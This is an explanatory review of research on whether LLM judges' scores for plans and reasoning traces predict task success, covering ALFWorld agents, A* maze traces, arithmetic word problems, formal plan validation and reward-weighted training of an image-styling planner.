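The four search correlations are all positive and average 0.13. Search plans had the lowest scores and therefore the most room to vary, which suggests that plan scores and success are weakly linked and that the ceiling hides this in the other modes. But Qwen3.6's search plans averaged 1.94, far from the ceiling, and their correlations with success were still only 0.158 and 0.181. The paper doesn't report the spread of scores, so nearly all of those plans may have received a 2, which would leave little variation to correlate with success.

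### A judge without a human check

Random errors in a judge's scores also weaken a correlation, multiplying it by the square root of the scores' reliability. Jia and colleagues' plan-quality judge, which ran on a much stronger model than Gemma, had an alpha of 0.628. If Gemma were equally reliable, an observed correlation of 0.18 would imply a true correlation of 0.23. If its reliability were only 0.25, the true correlation would be 0.36.

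Oota and colleagues don't report how consistently Gemma scores the same plan. The average scores changed little between the two runs, except for Qwen3.6's search plans. But an average over 134 plans can be stable even if the individual scores are noisy.

They also report no comparison between Gemma's scores and human ones. Appendix F describes the judge, gives its prompts and explains that no model judged its own plans. The paper's one human check was of a different tool, the program that tests whether agents followed their plans. So the results show that Gemma's scores were a poor guide to success, but they don't show that a careful person's scores would be.

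### What the extra attempts explain

Search mode tried about 3.3 candidate plans per task on average with DeepSeek-V4 and 3.2 with Qwen3.6. To measure how much this helped, Oota and colleagues ran an agent with no plan three times per task and had the judge from search mode pick the best run. They also counted how often at least one of the three runs succeeded, which is the most any judge could achieve. These figures are averages over three repetitions, so they differ slightly from those in the previous table.

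| | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt without a plan | 44.0% | 53.5% |
| Three attempts, judge picks one | 52.6% | 66.4% |
| Three attempts, at least one succeeds | 60.0% | 75.8% |
| Search | 91.8% | 79.6% |

For Qwen3.6, extra attempts could account for most of search's advantage over a single attempt without a plan. For DeepSeek-V4, search is still 32 points ahead of the best that three attempts without a plan could achieve.

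But hierarchical mode is a stronger baseline. With three attempts per task, it beat search, succeeding at least once on 96.3% of tasks for DeepSeek-V4 and 89.6% for Qwen3.6. This comparison favours hierarchical mode, because search had to choose among its attempts without knowing which had succeeded. Still, it shows that search's lead over the other modes needn't come from better plans.

DeepSeek-V4's plans scored 2.84 in both sequential mode and Plan+ReAct, but the success rate was 64% in sequential mode and 48% in Plan+ReAct. Extra attempts can't explain the gap, because each mode gets one attempt. The plans were also mostly of the same type. DeepSeek-V4 chose a sequential plan for at least 107 of the 134 Plan+ReAct tasks in every run. The difference probably comes from how the agent carried out the plan.

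### Plans that agents wrote and didn't follow

Giving the generic agent a plan barely raised its success rate, although the judge rated the plans highly. The rate rose from 44.0% to 48.0% with DeepSeek-V4 and from 53.5% to 54.0% with Qwen3.6.

Oota and colleagues wrote a program that matches each plan's steps with the agent's actions to check whether the agent followed the plan. A run keeps the plan's structure if every step the program can score appears in the right order, even with extra actions in between. On ALFWorld, only 27.4% of DeepSeek-V4's Plan+ReAct runs and 23.7% of Qwen3.6's kept the structure. The paper gives a range of 22–45% across ALFWorld, the web tasks of Mind2Web and the coding tasks of SWE-bench, but this range leaves out the SWE-bench result for Gemma, the third planner, which kept the structure in only 12.1% of runs. On WebArena, another set of web tasks, the three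 models ranged from 42% to 68%.

On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 kept the structure of longer plans less often: 37% of plans with four or five steps, 21% of those with six or seven, and none of the few with more than seven.

In one example, the agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. Its plan listed the fridge and the countertop as possible locations, and it found the tomato on the countertop. It then put the tomato in the microwave and spent the rest of the run opening, closing and examining things there. The published list of actions ends before the agent goes to the garbage can. The plan included every step the task needed, so a judge that read only the plan would have had no reason to expect this failure.

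The percentages are rough, because it is often unclear whether a run follows a plan. Two people who checked 100 runs agreed on 71% of them, with a kappa of 0.35. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other. Departing from a plan can also be the right decision, for example when the mug isn't where the plan assumed.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured compliance more reliably by using a simpler plan. They told coding agents to work through four phases: navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. A program assigned each action to a phase, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two people (kappa 0.99). The compliance score combines three quantities between 0 and 1:

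compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the planned phases that occur, and order is the share that first occur in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. An agent that navigates, patches and submits scores 0.5 on coverage, 0.5 on order and 1 on fidelity, so its compliance is 0.63.

Across 21,120 runs under eight versions of the plan, these agents did better with the standard plan than with none, and a poor plan was worse than none. Reminding the agent of the plan every five steps reduced violations and raised the success rate. So both a plan's content and whether the agent follows it can affect the outcome. The researchers deliberately removed, added or reordered phases, so their plans probably differed more than the ALFWorld plans, nearly all of which scored close to 3.

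An agent can also follow a plan closely without benefiting from it. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which of two useful records to look up first. In retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up record A first in 91% of runs with the A-first plan, 85% with no plan, and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Switching the plan reversed the agent's choice, an effect that comparing only the A-first plan with no plan would have mostly missed. When agents worked through whole tasks, the plans changed success rates by between −19.4 and +8.3 points compared with no plan, and none of the changes in retail or airline tasks was statistically clear. Both orders were acceptable, so there was little reason to expect a large gain.

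Failure to follow the plan only partly explains the ALFWorld correlations. In the four modes with their own executors, software hands out the steps in the declared order, yet plan quality predicts success hardly any better than it does under Plan+ReAct. But the software controls only the order. The prompts for predefined, hierarchical and search mode instruct the model carrying out a step to treat it as a hint and ignore it if the task needs something else, so the model can succeed despite a bad plan or depart from a good one.

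### A plan for an unseen house

The judge has no more information about the house than the planner does. The plan "Go to the counter, take the mug, wash it in the sink" is equally sensible whether the mug is on the counter or in a cupboard, and should get the same score. Success may depend on where the mug is and how the agent searches for it. Even a perfect judge of plans couldn't predict this part of the outcome, so using a larger model wouldn't help.

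This explanation fits the results well. The planner prompts contain a sample plan for washing a mug, so plans for similar tasks probably resemble one another closely. Their scores may then differ largely because of wording, while the house and the executor determine which plans succeed. One could test this by having the judge score the same plans again with a list of where everything is. If the correlations rose, the missing information was part of the problem.

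In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a case where judged quality and success rose together. Their judge checks plans against reference trajectories, so it has some evidence of what works in the environment. It marks each plan as correct or incorrect, grades it from 0 to 1, and looks for six kinds of error, including broken constraints, illogical order and invented facts. The researchers used this scheme to guide three models in refining their plans for 200 tool-use tasks from ToolSandbox and 200 tasks from τ²-bench. The refined plans got higher grades, and agents performed better when carrying them out.

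This is better evidence that improving a plan can help than a correlation between existing plans would be. However, refining a plan also gives the model more time to think about the task, which could raise both the grade and the success rate. Comparing these plans with ones the model revised for as long without the judge's criteria would help.

### Failures without a wrong step

Scores for an agent's individual steps also seem less closely tied to the outcome than scores for steps in mathematics. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges by rewarding them only for predicting whether a whole solution or run was correct. The judges also labelled each step, but these labels didn't affect the reward. If finding the wrong steps helps a judge predict the outcome, training on outcomes should improve its step labels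 too.

Judges became much better at finding the first wrong step in mathematics, but only slightly better on agent runs. With Qwen3 4B Thinking as the base model, the F1 score in mathematics rose from 60.3 to 85.2, while the share of agent runs in which the judge correctly identified the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. The measures differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the other model tested on both showed the same contrast.

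The researchers explain that agents often fail because of missing actions, insufficient evidence or unproductive exploration, none of which requires a clearly wrong step. If the mug agent finds the mug, carries it to the shelf and puts it down without washing it, each action may look fine by itself. The task fails because the agent never washed the mug, and a missing action can't be labelled.

They also derive a lower bound on how much a judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

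information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to the judge's errors − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the steps are labelled

Suppose half of all runs succeed and the judge can't tell which before it reasons, so the uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time after reasoning, its errors account for 0.47 bits of that. In mathematics, the step labels may fully determine the outcome, in which case the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. In an agent task, the labels might leave a 20% chance of being wrong about the outcome, which is 0.72 bits. Subtracting this too puts the bound below zero, so a judge could predict the outcome well without learning which steps were wrong.

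Evidence from mathematics supports the same conclusion. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models very rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. But when models had to pick the better of two responses, a correct choice often came with a flawed justification (26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They attribute the difference to guessing, since there are only two choices. Guessing is a different explanation from missing actions, and it applies less to household tasks, which an agent can't complete with a single guess.

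The agent runs in Fan and colleagues' test come from Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, who had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. After a mistake, later steps that depended on it also counted as incorrect until the agent fixed it. Even so, many steps in failed runs were correct:

| Tasks | Correct steps in failed runs | Correct steps in successful runs |
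|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions answered from Wikipedia) | 25.5% | 82.3% |
| GAIA (web research) | 27.1% | 80.9% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 47.3% | 89.3% |
| BFCL (multi-step tool use) | 64.3% | 91.8% |

This only partly supports the explanation about missing actions. Failed BFCL runs averaged 9.6 steps, and about a third of those steps were incorrect, so a typical failed run probably included visible errors. The table doesn't show how many failed runs had none.

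The labels also show that step scores can favour weak agents. Qwen3 4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks and so had fewer chances to make further mistakes.

Step labels can still be useful alongside a verdict on the outcome. In one experiment, judges chose among eight runs for each GAIA question. They either took the first run they thought had succeeded or also used their step labels to choose among the apparent successes. Adding the step labels improved the results for all five judges. The best result rose from 56.6% to 64.2%, but these percentages are consistent with a set of only 53 questions, so the gain would be four questions.

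## Planning problems where the reasoning can be checked exactly

An LLM judge's plan scores barely predicted success on household tasks, possibly because the judge was inaccurate. In mazes and formal planning problems, a program can check both the reasoning and the plan, so researchers can test how well scores from a judge that made no mistakes would predict success.

### One small maze by hand

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small language models to find routes through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Each training example contained a maze, a trace from A* and a correct route. A* is a standard search algorithm that keeps an "open list" of cells it could visit next. Each cell on the list has two numbers: g, the steps taken to reach it, and h, the steps it would take to get from there to the goal if there were no walls. At each step, A* visits the cell with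 the lowest sum of g and h, marks it as "closed", and adds its free neighbours to the list. It stops when it closes the goal.

Here is an invented maze of eight cells:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | free | free | free | free |
| y = 0 | start | free | wall | goal |

A* would search it like this:

| Cell closed | g + h | Cells added to the open list |
|---|---|---|
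| (0,0), the start | 0 + 3 | (1,0) at 1 + 2, and (0,1) at 1 + 4 |
| (1,0) | 1 + 2 | (1,1) at 2 + 3 |
| (1,1) | 2 + 3 | (2,1) at 3 + 2 |
| (2,1) | 3 + 2 | (3,1) at 4 + 1 |
| (3,1) | 4 + 1 | (3,0) at 5 + 0 |
| (3,0), the goal | 5 + 0 | |

After the start, A* closes (1,0) because its total of 3 is lower than the 5 for (0,1). The next choice is a tie at 5, which A* breaks in the table by choosing the cell nearer the goal. The route is right, up, right, right, down. In the training data, each event is a line such as "create 1 0 c1 c2", which means A* added cell (1,0) with a g of 1 and an h of 2.

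The trace checker replays these lines and keeps its own lists. It rejects a trace that is malformed, enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't a neighbour, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or never reaches the goal. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different route from the one the model gives. If a model leaves out the line that adds (2,1) but still closes that cell and gives the right route, its trace is invalid even though its plan is correct.

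The checker is exact, but someone still had to choose what counts as a valid trace. One missing line invalidates a whole trace, yet none of the listed errors concerns the order of the search. A model that closed (0,1) before (1,0) would apparently pass, although A* wouldn't close them in that order.

### How often valid traces went with correct plans

The models had about 380 million parameters and learned from 500,000 mazes. One model trained on mazes without loops, the other on mazes with randomly placed walls. Valmeekam and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 mazes of each of five kinds. On the three kinds that the no-loop model could solve at all, its trace was valid 92.0% to 97.7% of the time when it found a correct route. For the random-wall model, the range was 81.1% to 93.0%.

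The researchers describe this as a pronounced lack of correlation between correct solutions and valid traces. But those percentages cover only the correct routes, and a correlation also depends on how often the trace is valid when the route is wrong. The table includes figures for wrong routes, calculated from the paper's breakdown of errors, for the random-wall model over all five kinds of maze, before and after reinforcement learning on correct solutions.

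| Random-wall model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct routes | 44.7% | 68.1% |
| Valid traces | 39.7% | 32.8% |
| Correct routes when the trace is valid | 97% | 99% |
| Correct routes when the trace is invalid | 10% | 53% |
| Correlation between validity and correctness | 0.86 | 0.46 |

Before reinforcement learning, an exact check of the trace predicted success very well. This is partly true by construction, since a valid trace has to reach the goal and match the route, so the invalid traces are more informative. At first they nearly always came with a wrong route, but after reinforcement learning more than half came with a correct one. The model had become better at solving mazes but worse at writing A* traces, so the same exact check predicted success much less well.

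That didn't happen to the no-loop model. On its own kind of maze, its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of correct routes with valid traces also rose slightly. So rewarding only the outcome can weaken the link between correct answers and valid reasoning, but it doesn't always.

Correct routes were also less likely to have valid traces on harder mazes. In a separate experiment, a model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens wrote valid traces for 87.9% of its correct routes at those lengths, but for only 51.8% on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Longer traces have more places for an error, but that explains only part of the drop. At about five tokens a line, the hardest traces have about 850 lines, and if the error rate per line had stayed the same, validity would have fallen only to about 78%. The error rate per line therefore rose, but only to about one in 1,300,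 so a judge that averaged its scores over the lines would still give an invalid trace nearly full marks.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the training mazes. Each example kept its correct route but had a trace from a different maze, so a model could learn the format of an A* trace but not how to search the maze it was given. Every trace these models wrote was invalid. The table shows how often models found a correct route, including the larger Qwen3 8B, which had ordinary pretraining before the researchers fine-tuned it on mazes.

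| Model | Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Mismatched traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no-loop | No loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Small, no-loop | Cave-like | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Small, random-wall | Random walls | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Small, random-wall | Cave-like | Not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, no-loop | No loops | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, no-loop | Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
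| Qwen3 8B, no-loop | Cave-like | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

For the small models, mismatched traces worked about as well as correct ones and sometimes far better. A developer who chose between the two random-wall models by trace validity would have picked the worse one.

With Qwen3 8B, by contrast, correct traces led to better results than mismatched ones on all five kinds of maze, and mismatched traces were worse than no traces on four of the five. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the others, but they fit the narrower claim that some models can do well with meaningless traces. The researchers also suspect that Qwen had already seen mazes in pretraining, which would explain why it hardly needed traces on the familiar kind.

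### Sums that look right

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the maze study, replaces the mazes with artificial school mathematics word problems. For each problem, a program can identify which quantities each step should use. The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23.

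| Operations | Accuracy, correct traces | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Accuracy, no traces | Accuracy, mismatched traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 24.7% | 19.9% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 18.0% | 16.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 17.7% | 17.4% |

Always answering 0 would score about 15%, so the models with mismatched traces had learned almost nothing useful for the longer problems. Here, unlike in the small maze models, mismatched traces did no better than no traces, while correct traces helped greatly. In both studies, a correct answer was weaker evidence of valid reasoning on problems harder than those in the training data.

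Of the 750 invalid traces that led to correct answers at 23 operations, 352 didn't parse. Another 384 had correct arithmetic but failed when the checker compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity. Suppose a kitchen has 12 mugs and 12 plates, and a model subtracts 5 from the plates instead of the mugs. It still gets 7, and a judge that read only the trace would find no error in the subtraction.

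Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on traces with the tokens scrambled in roughly the first tenth of the sentences. None of the traces it wrote passed the checker, but it scored 98.5% on problems with 15 operations and 60.1% on those with 23, as good as the model trained on clean traces. The scrambled sentences still contained the names and numbers, so the model may have been able to use them even though a person couldn't read the sentences.

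Redundancy depended heavily on the training traces. A model trained on the shortest valid traces left out unnecessary quantities 99.9% of the time on 15-operation problems, which could be mistaken for good planning. A model trained on traces that computed every quantity left out the unnecessary ones only 40.2% of the time. When the researchers kept a problem's text but asked about a different quantity, the first model sometimes computed steps needed only for the original question. A low redundancy score can therefore reflect patterns learned in training rather than planning for the problem at hand. Trace length is no more reliable as a measure of effort. On familiar mazes, the length of the no-loop model's traces rose with the length of A*'s traces (rank correlation 0.98), but on random-wall mazes the two were unrelated (0.02).

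### What a checker might not recognise

An invalid trace may still contain useful reasoning in a form the checker doesn't accept. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The person would write whatever helped them continue, perhaps in a private code. The paper gives the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but writes each one with 10 added: 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program subtracts the 10 before each calculation and before the final answer. A checker would mark every intermediate number wrong, even though the program uses them to reach the correct answer.

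Experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) support this view. Keeping only the numbers and symbols in the reasoning had little effect on accuracy. Replacing written numbers with special tokens that have no readable meaning even improved accuracy on multiplication of five-digit numbers. The model needed the intermediate results, but they did not have to be written in words.

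A private code is a less convincing explanation for the mismatched maze traces. The researchers assigned those traces at random, so a model gained nothing during that training by putting information about the current maze into them. More likely, the extra tokens give the model more computation before it commits to a route. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) presents content and added computation as rival explanations for why reasoning text helps, and its title favors content. Each explanation could be true of different models.

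The other main objection is that tiny models trained on one puzzle may not resemble large ones. Puduppully and colleagues accept this and say researchers must test frontier models directly. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary pretrained models on competition mathematics. It measured the utility of partial chains of thought with the continuation test that Lee and Hockenmaier describe, running 128 continuations from each point.

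When a weaker model received as little as the first 20% of a stronger model's reasoning, it could solve problems it had previously failed, which is hard to explain by the amount of text alone. But the test measures whether reasoning is useful, not whether it is valid. Some of the largest gains came from steps that looked trivial to the researchers. Some correct solutions also had a near-zero chance of success until the very end, which the researchers attribute mostly to guessing. These made up 20% of Qwen2.5 1.5B's correct solutions on difficult problems and none of Qwen3 32B's.

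### Reasoning that people find easy to follow

A judge might reward clarity instead of checking validity. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested whether clear reasoning makes better training material. The raters were people, not LLMs, and the task was answering questions, not planning. A typical question lists someone's jobs with dates and asks where else they worked while at a particular university.

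The researchers fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four kinds of trace. They also recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind, who read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5.

| Training traces | "Helped me understand why" | Mental demand | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 3.31 | 4.65 | Highest for three of the four models |
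| Summaries of that reasoning | 4.53 | 2.87 | In between |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.29 | 2.92 | In between |
| Short, correct traces written by a program | 4.86 | 2.31 | Lowest |

The paper calls the ratings medians, but values such as 3.31 must be averages of some kind. The models trained on the traces that people found hardest to follow performed best, and those trained on the clearest traces performed worst. A rubric that rewarded clarity would have ranked the traces in nearly the reverse order of their value for training.

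The clearest traces were also very short, at about 45 tokens. They named the kind of overlap in time and quoted the relevant fact. DeepSeek-R1's traces were much longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of clarity from that of length or detail.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a companion paper by the same team, avoids this problem by comparing correct and incorrect traces in the same short format. Training on correct traces produced the more accurate model in four of seven comparisons, and beat training on answers alone in only two. On the questions about dates, Qwen3 1.7B scored 52.9% after training on correct traces and 63.9% after training on incorrect ones. On questions from a search engine, it scored higher after training on correct traces, 26.3% against 20.3%. Even after training on correct traces, Qwen identified the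 kind of overlap correctly only 47% of the time, so the reasoning it produced was often wrong.

### Legal actions and reached goals

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al. (2026) checked plans action by action. They wrote 50 tasks, such as moving packages, stacking blocks and assigning hospital beds. The LLMs read a plain-English description, while a formal model hidden from them specifies what each action requires and changes.

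A plan is executable if every action is possible when the agent takes it. It succeeds if it is executable and the final state meets the goal. For example, a plan that washes a mug before picking it up isn't executable, while a plan that leaves out the washing is executable but doesn't meet the goal. Ten of the tasks have no solution, and an agent succeeds on those only by recognising that they can't be solved.

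The first two rows of the table show models that wrote a complete plan, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The other two show ReAct agents, which acted one step at a time. The figures are success rates on the 40 solvable tasks.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 12.5% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Reasoning, then plan | 27.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 62.5% |
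| ReAct | 7.5% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| ReAct with a critic | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 32.5% |

Three models' success rates rose by 15 to 20 percentage points when they reasoned first, and the fourth's fell slightly. None of the gains is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but with 40 tasks a gain had to reach 25 points to be significant. GPT-4o solved nine tasks only with reasoning and one only without it, so reasoning probably helped it. The researchers didn't check the reasoning, so the results don't show whether valid reasoning helped more than invalid reasoning.

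Across all the prompting methods, 89% of the failed plans contained an impossible action, and few executable plans missed the goal. An exact check of each action would therefore have caught that 89% and located the first bad step in each plan, without any judgement of the plan's overall quality.

The critic, a second call to the same model, reviewed each action before the agent took it. It read the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the current state. If an agent wrongly assumes it is holding a mug, its history suggests the same thing to the critic. The agents could inspect the state, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. The critic improved no model's success rate. Impossible actions ended 66% of episodes with the critic and 67% without it. The critic's rejections also used up the agent's limited calls, so 15.0% of episodes ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% without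 the critic.

The critic also recognised none of the unsolvable tasks. Across all methods, the models recognised 8.9% of them, which fits the trouble that judges had with feasibility on computer-use steps. All four models are fairly old and none was trained for long reasoning, so newer ones may do better.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues propose replacing the critic with an exact validator that blocks impossible actions, but they didn't test whether agents would recover after a block. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) used a validator during training instead. The models wrote out the state before and after every action, and the validator checked each change. On a block-stacking task, Llama-3 8B's share of valid plans rose from 28% to 78% after an earlier stage of training without the validator, then to 94% after training with it.

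Explaining which requirement an action had broken worked better than only marking the action invalid, by 5 to 15 points on the three kinds of task. This suggests that exact feedback on individual steps is useful. But the models also learned from feedback on whether the whole plan was correct, and Verma and colleagues didn't train a model on mismatched reasoning for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depended on the reasoning being valid.

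## Training planners on scored reasoning

Few tasks have a validator that can check each step of a plan, so developers who want to train a model on its reasoning usually need a judge. In ClawTrack, models trained on the successful runs that a judge scored highest completed more tasks. An image-editing planner uses a looser version of this approach, in which good reasoning can make up for a poor result.

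### Four stages from a photograph to a painting

A request such as "Transform this to a Renaissance oil painting" leaves an image editor to guess the period, the colours and what to preserve. Mukherjee, Petrangeli and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Planning with Reasoning for Image Styling via Offline RL*, trained small models to settle these questions before any editing starts. Their system works in four stages:

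1. A model describes the original image in ten respects, such as location, season, weather and lighting.
2. The planner chooses a sequence of tool calls, usually two to five, and writes a short piece of reasoning for each.
3. The system turns the plan into one precise instruction.
4. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, carries out the instruction. Training never changes the editor.

The example plan for the Renaissance request sets the period to the 1500s, specifies oil paint, limits the palette to warm earth tones and adds strong contrasts of light and dark. The reason given for the palette is that it matches the pigments of the period.

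The planner's tools return nothing when it calls them, unlike most agents' tools. The calls only feed into the editor's instruction, and much of the reasoning never reaches the editor. In one case, the user wanted an autumn vineyard turned into a field of spring tulips with "emerging technology". The planner wrote about 100 words of reasoning for its three calls, and the editor received an instruction of about 20 words.

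### A reward that is mostly about the plan

Qwen3-VL-8B generated the training data, three sets of about 10,000 trajectories. After the editor produced an image, the same model graded the whole trajectory from 0 to 5 on each of 17 dimensions, 11 for the plan and 6 for the image. The reward is the average of the 17 scores, so the plan scores make up 65% of the weight.

Suppose a plan gets 5 on all 11 dimensions and the image gets 3 on all 6. The reward is (11 × 5 + 6 × 3) / 17, or 4.29. If the plan gets 3s and the image gets 5s, the reward is 3.71. The researchers treat 4.0 as the threshold for a good example, so only the example with the worse image qualifies. In the tulip field example, a real case of this kind, the judge gave 5 for the plan and its reasoning, 3 for the image and 4 overall.

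The paper defines the reward inconsistently, though. An appendix uses six weighted criteria, all about the edited image, such as how well it meets the request (30%) and how attractive it is (25%). Under that definition, a good plan couldn't make up for a poor image. The worked examples fit the 17-dimension version better, because they include scores for the plan and the reasoning.

### Turning scores into training weights

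Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce every example equally well. For each trajectory i there is a loss Lᵢ, which is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to its reasoning and tool calls. Training lowers the average loss. Reward-weighted training lowers a weighted average instead, where rᵢ is the trajectory's reward:

reward-weighted loss = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = max(rᵢ − 3, 0)

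A trajectory with a reward of 5 therefore counts twice as much as one with a reward of 4, and anything at or below 3 counts for nothing. Standardised reward-weighted training measures each reward against the mean:

standardised loss = Σ zᵢLᵢ / n, with zᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation

Here n is the number of trajectories. Trajectories that score below the mean get negative weights, so training makes them less likely. The table compares these methods with simple filtering, which keeps trajectories that score at least 4.0 and weights them equally. The table uses the mean reward of the simplest dataset, 3.92, and an invented standard deviation of 0.5.

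| Plan marks | Image marks | Reward | Filtering | Reward weight | Standardised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.00 | Kept | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.29 | Kept | 1.29 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.71 | Dropped | 0.71 | −0.43 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.59 | Dropped | 0.59 | −0.66 |

A perfect image with a mediocre plan gets only slightly more weight than a terrible image with a perfect plan, and standardised training steers the model away from both.

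*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai et al., 2025) explains why weighting trajectories by their reward during fine-tuning should raise the expected reward of agents that ask clarifying questions. Let r be a trajectory's reward, and let u be its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The new model's expected reward is the average of r × u over the collected trajectories. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, that average is at least the average of r × (1 + log u), provided no reward is negative. Training can change only the reward-weighted log-probability in this lower bound, so increasing it raises the lower bound on the expected reward.

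The lower bound can be far below the true value when the new model differs a lot from the old one. Standardised rewards can be negative, so the guarantee doesn't hold for them, but they have lower variance. If every reward lies between 9 and 10, for example, unstandardised weights are all large and nearly equal, so differences in quality are hard to learn from.

In the clarifying-question work, the mean and standard deviation can depend on the request. The image planner's published algorithm computes them over the whole dataset, so a mediocre plan for an easy request can get a positive weight while the best plan for a difficult request gets a negative one. With any method, the mathematics applies to the judged reward, which here consists mostly of marks for the plan.

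### The model that wrote the plans also graded them

The human check matters because Qwen3-VL-8B could obviously have favoured its own style. According to the text, three annotators evaluated 3,000 samples and 77% passed. But the results table covers only 873 samples, of which 672 passed (77.0%), 130 partly passed and 71 failed.

People failed only 71 of the 873 samples, which shows that most of the training data looked acceptable to them, but not that the rewards were accurate. The researchers deliberately drew 20% of the sample from trajectories with a reward below 3.0. If the 873 kept that proportion, about 175 had such a reward, so even if all 71 failures were among them, people at least partly accepted more than half of the trajectories that the model had graded worst. The paper doesn't give pass rates by reward, which would have tested the grader directly.

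When several annotators rated the same sample, they gave exactly the same rating 63% to 66% of the time, only slightly more than the 62% expected by chance.

A different judge, GPT-4o, graded the finished planners, which reduces the risk that Qwen's preferences decided the results. However, according to one appendix, GPT-4o wrote the training plans. If that is right, GPT-4o was grading models that had learned to imitate it.

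### Reasoning scores beside the images

GPT-4o scored the planners' reasoning from 0 to 100 for conciseness, completeness and specificity. It also gave five scores for the choice of actions and separate scores for the images. In the table, "plan" combines the reasoning and action scores, and a dash marks a reasoning score missing from the paper. The paper uses different labels for the harder dataset, so "varied edits" here means the one described as having 83 themes.

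The last method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model to favour the higher-reward trajectory in each pair for the same request. The last column shows results from a separate study in which people compared the six methods' images, pooled over all datasets and model sizes.

| Training method | Simple edits, 4B: reasoning | Plan | Image | Varied edits, 8B: reasoning | Plan | Image | Human first places |
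|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.93 | 82.01 | 77.28 | 79.00 | 82.66 | 82.96 | 49 |
| Standard | 76.95 | 79.32 | 77.60 | 79.70 | 82.87 | 82.61 | 61 |
| Filtered | – | 79.50 | 78.35 | – | 82.58 | 82.90 | 69 |
| Reward-weighted | 79.15 | 82.09 | 79.33 | – | 82.59 | 83.55 | 74 |
| Standardised | – | 80.37 | 78.65 | 79.72 | 83.08 | 83.60 | 83 |
| DPO | – | 81.12 | 78.27 | – | 82.57 | 85.41 | 77 |

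On simple edits, reward-weighted training produced both the best reasoning and the best images. On varied edits with the 8B model, standardised training produced the best reasoning, but DPO produced the best images despite having the lowest plan score of the six methods.

The 4B model showed the same pattern on varied edits. Standardised training had the highest scores for reasoning (79.26) and for the plan (81.57) but ranked fourth on images. DPO again had the lowest plan score (79.82) and the best images.

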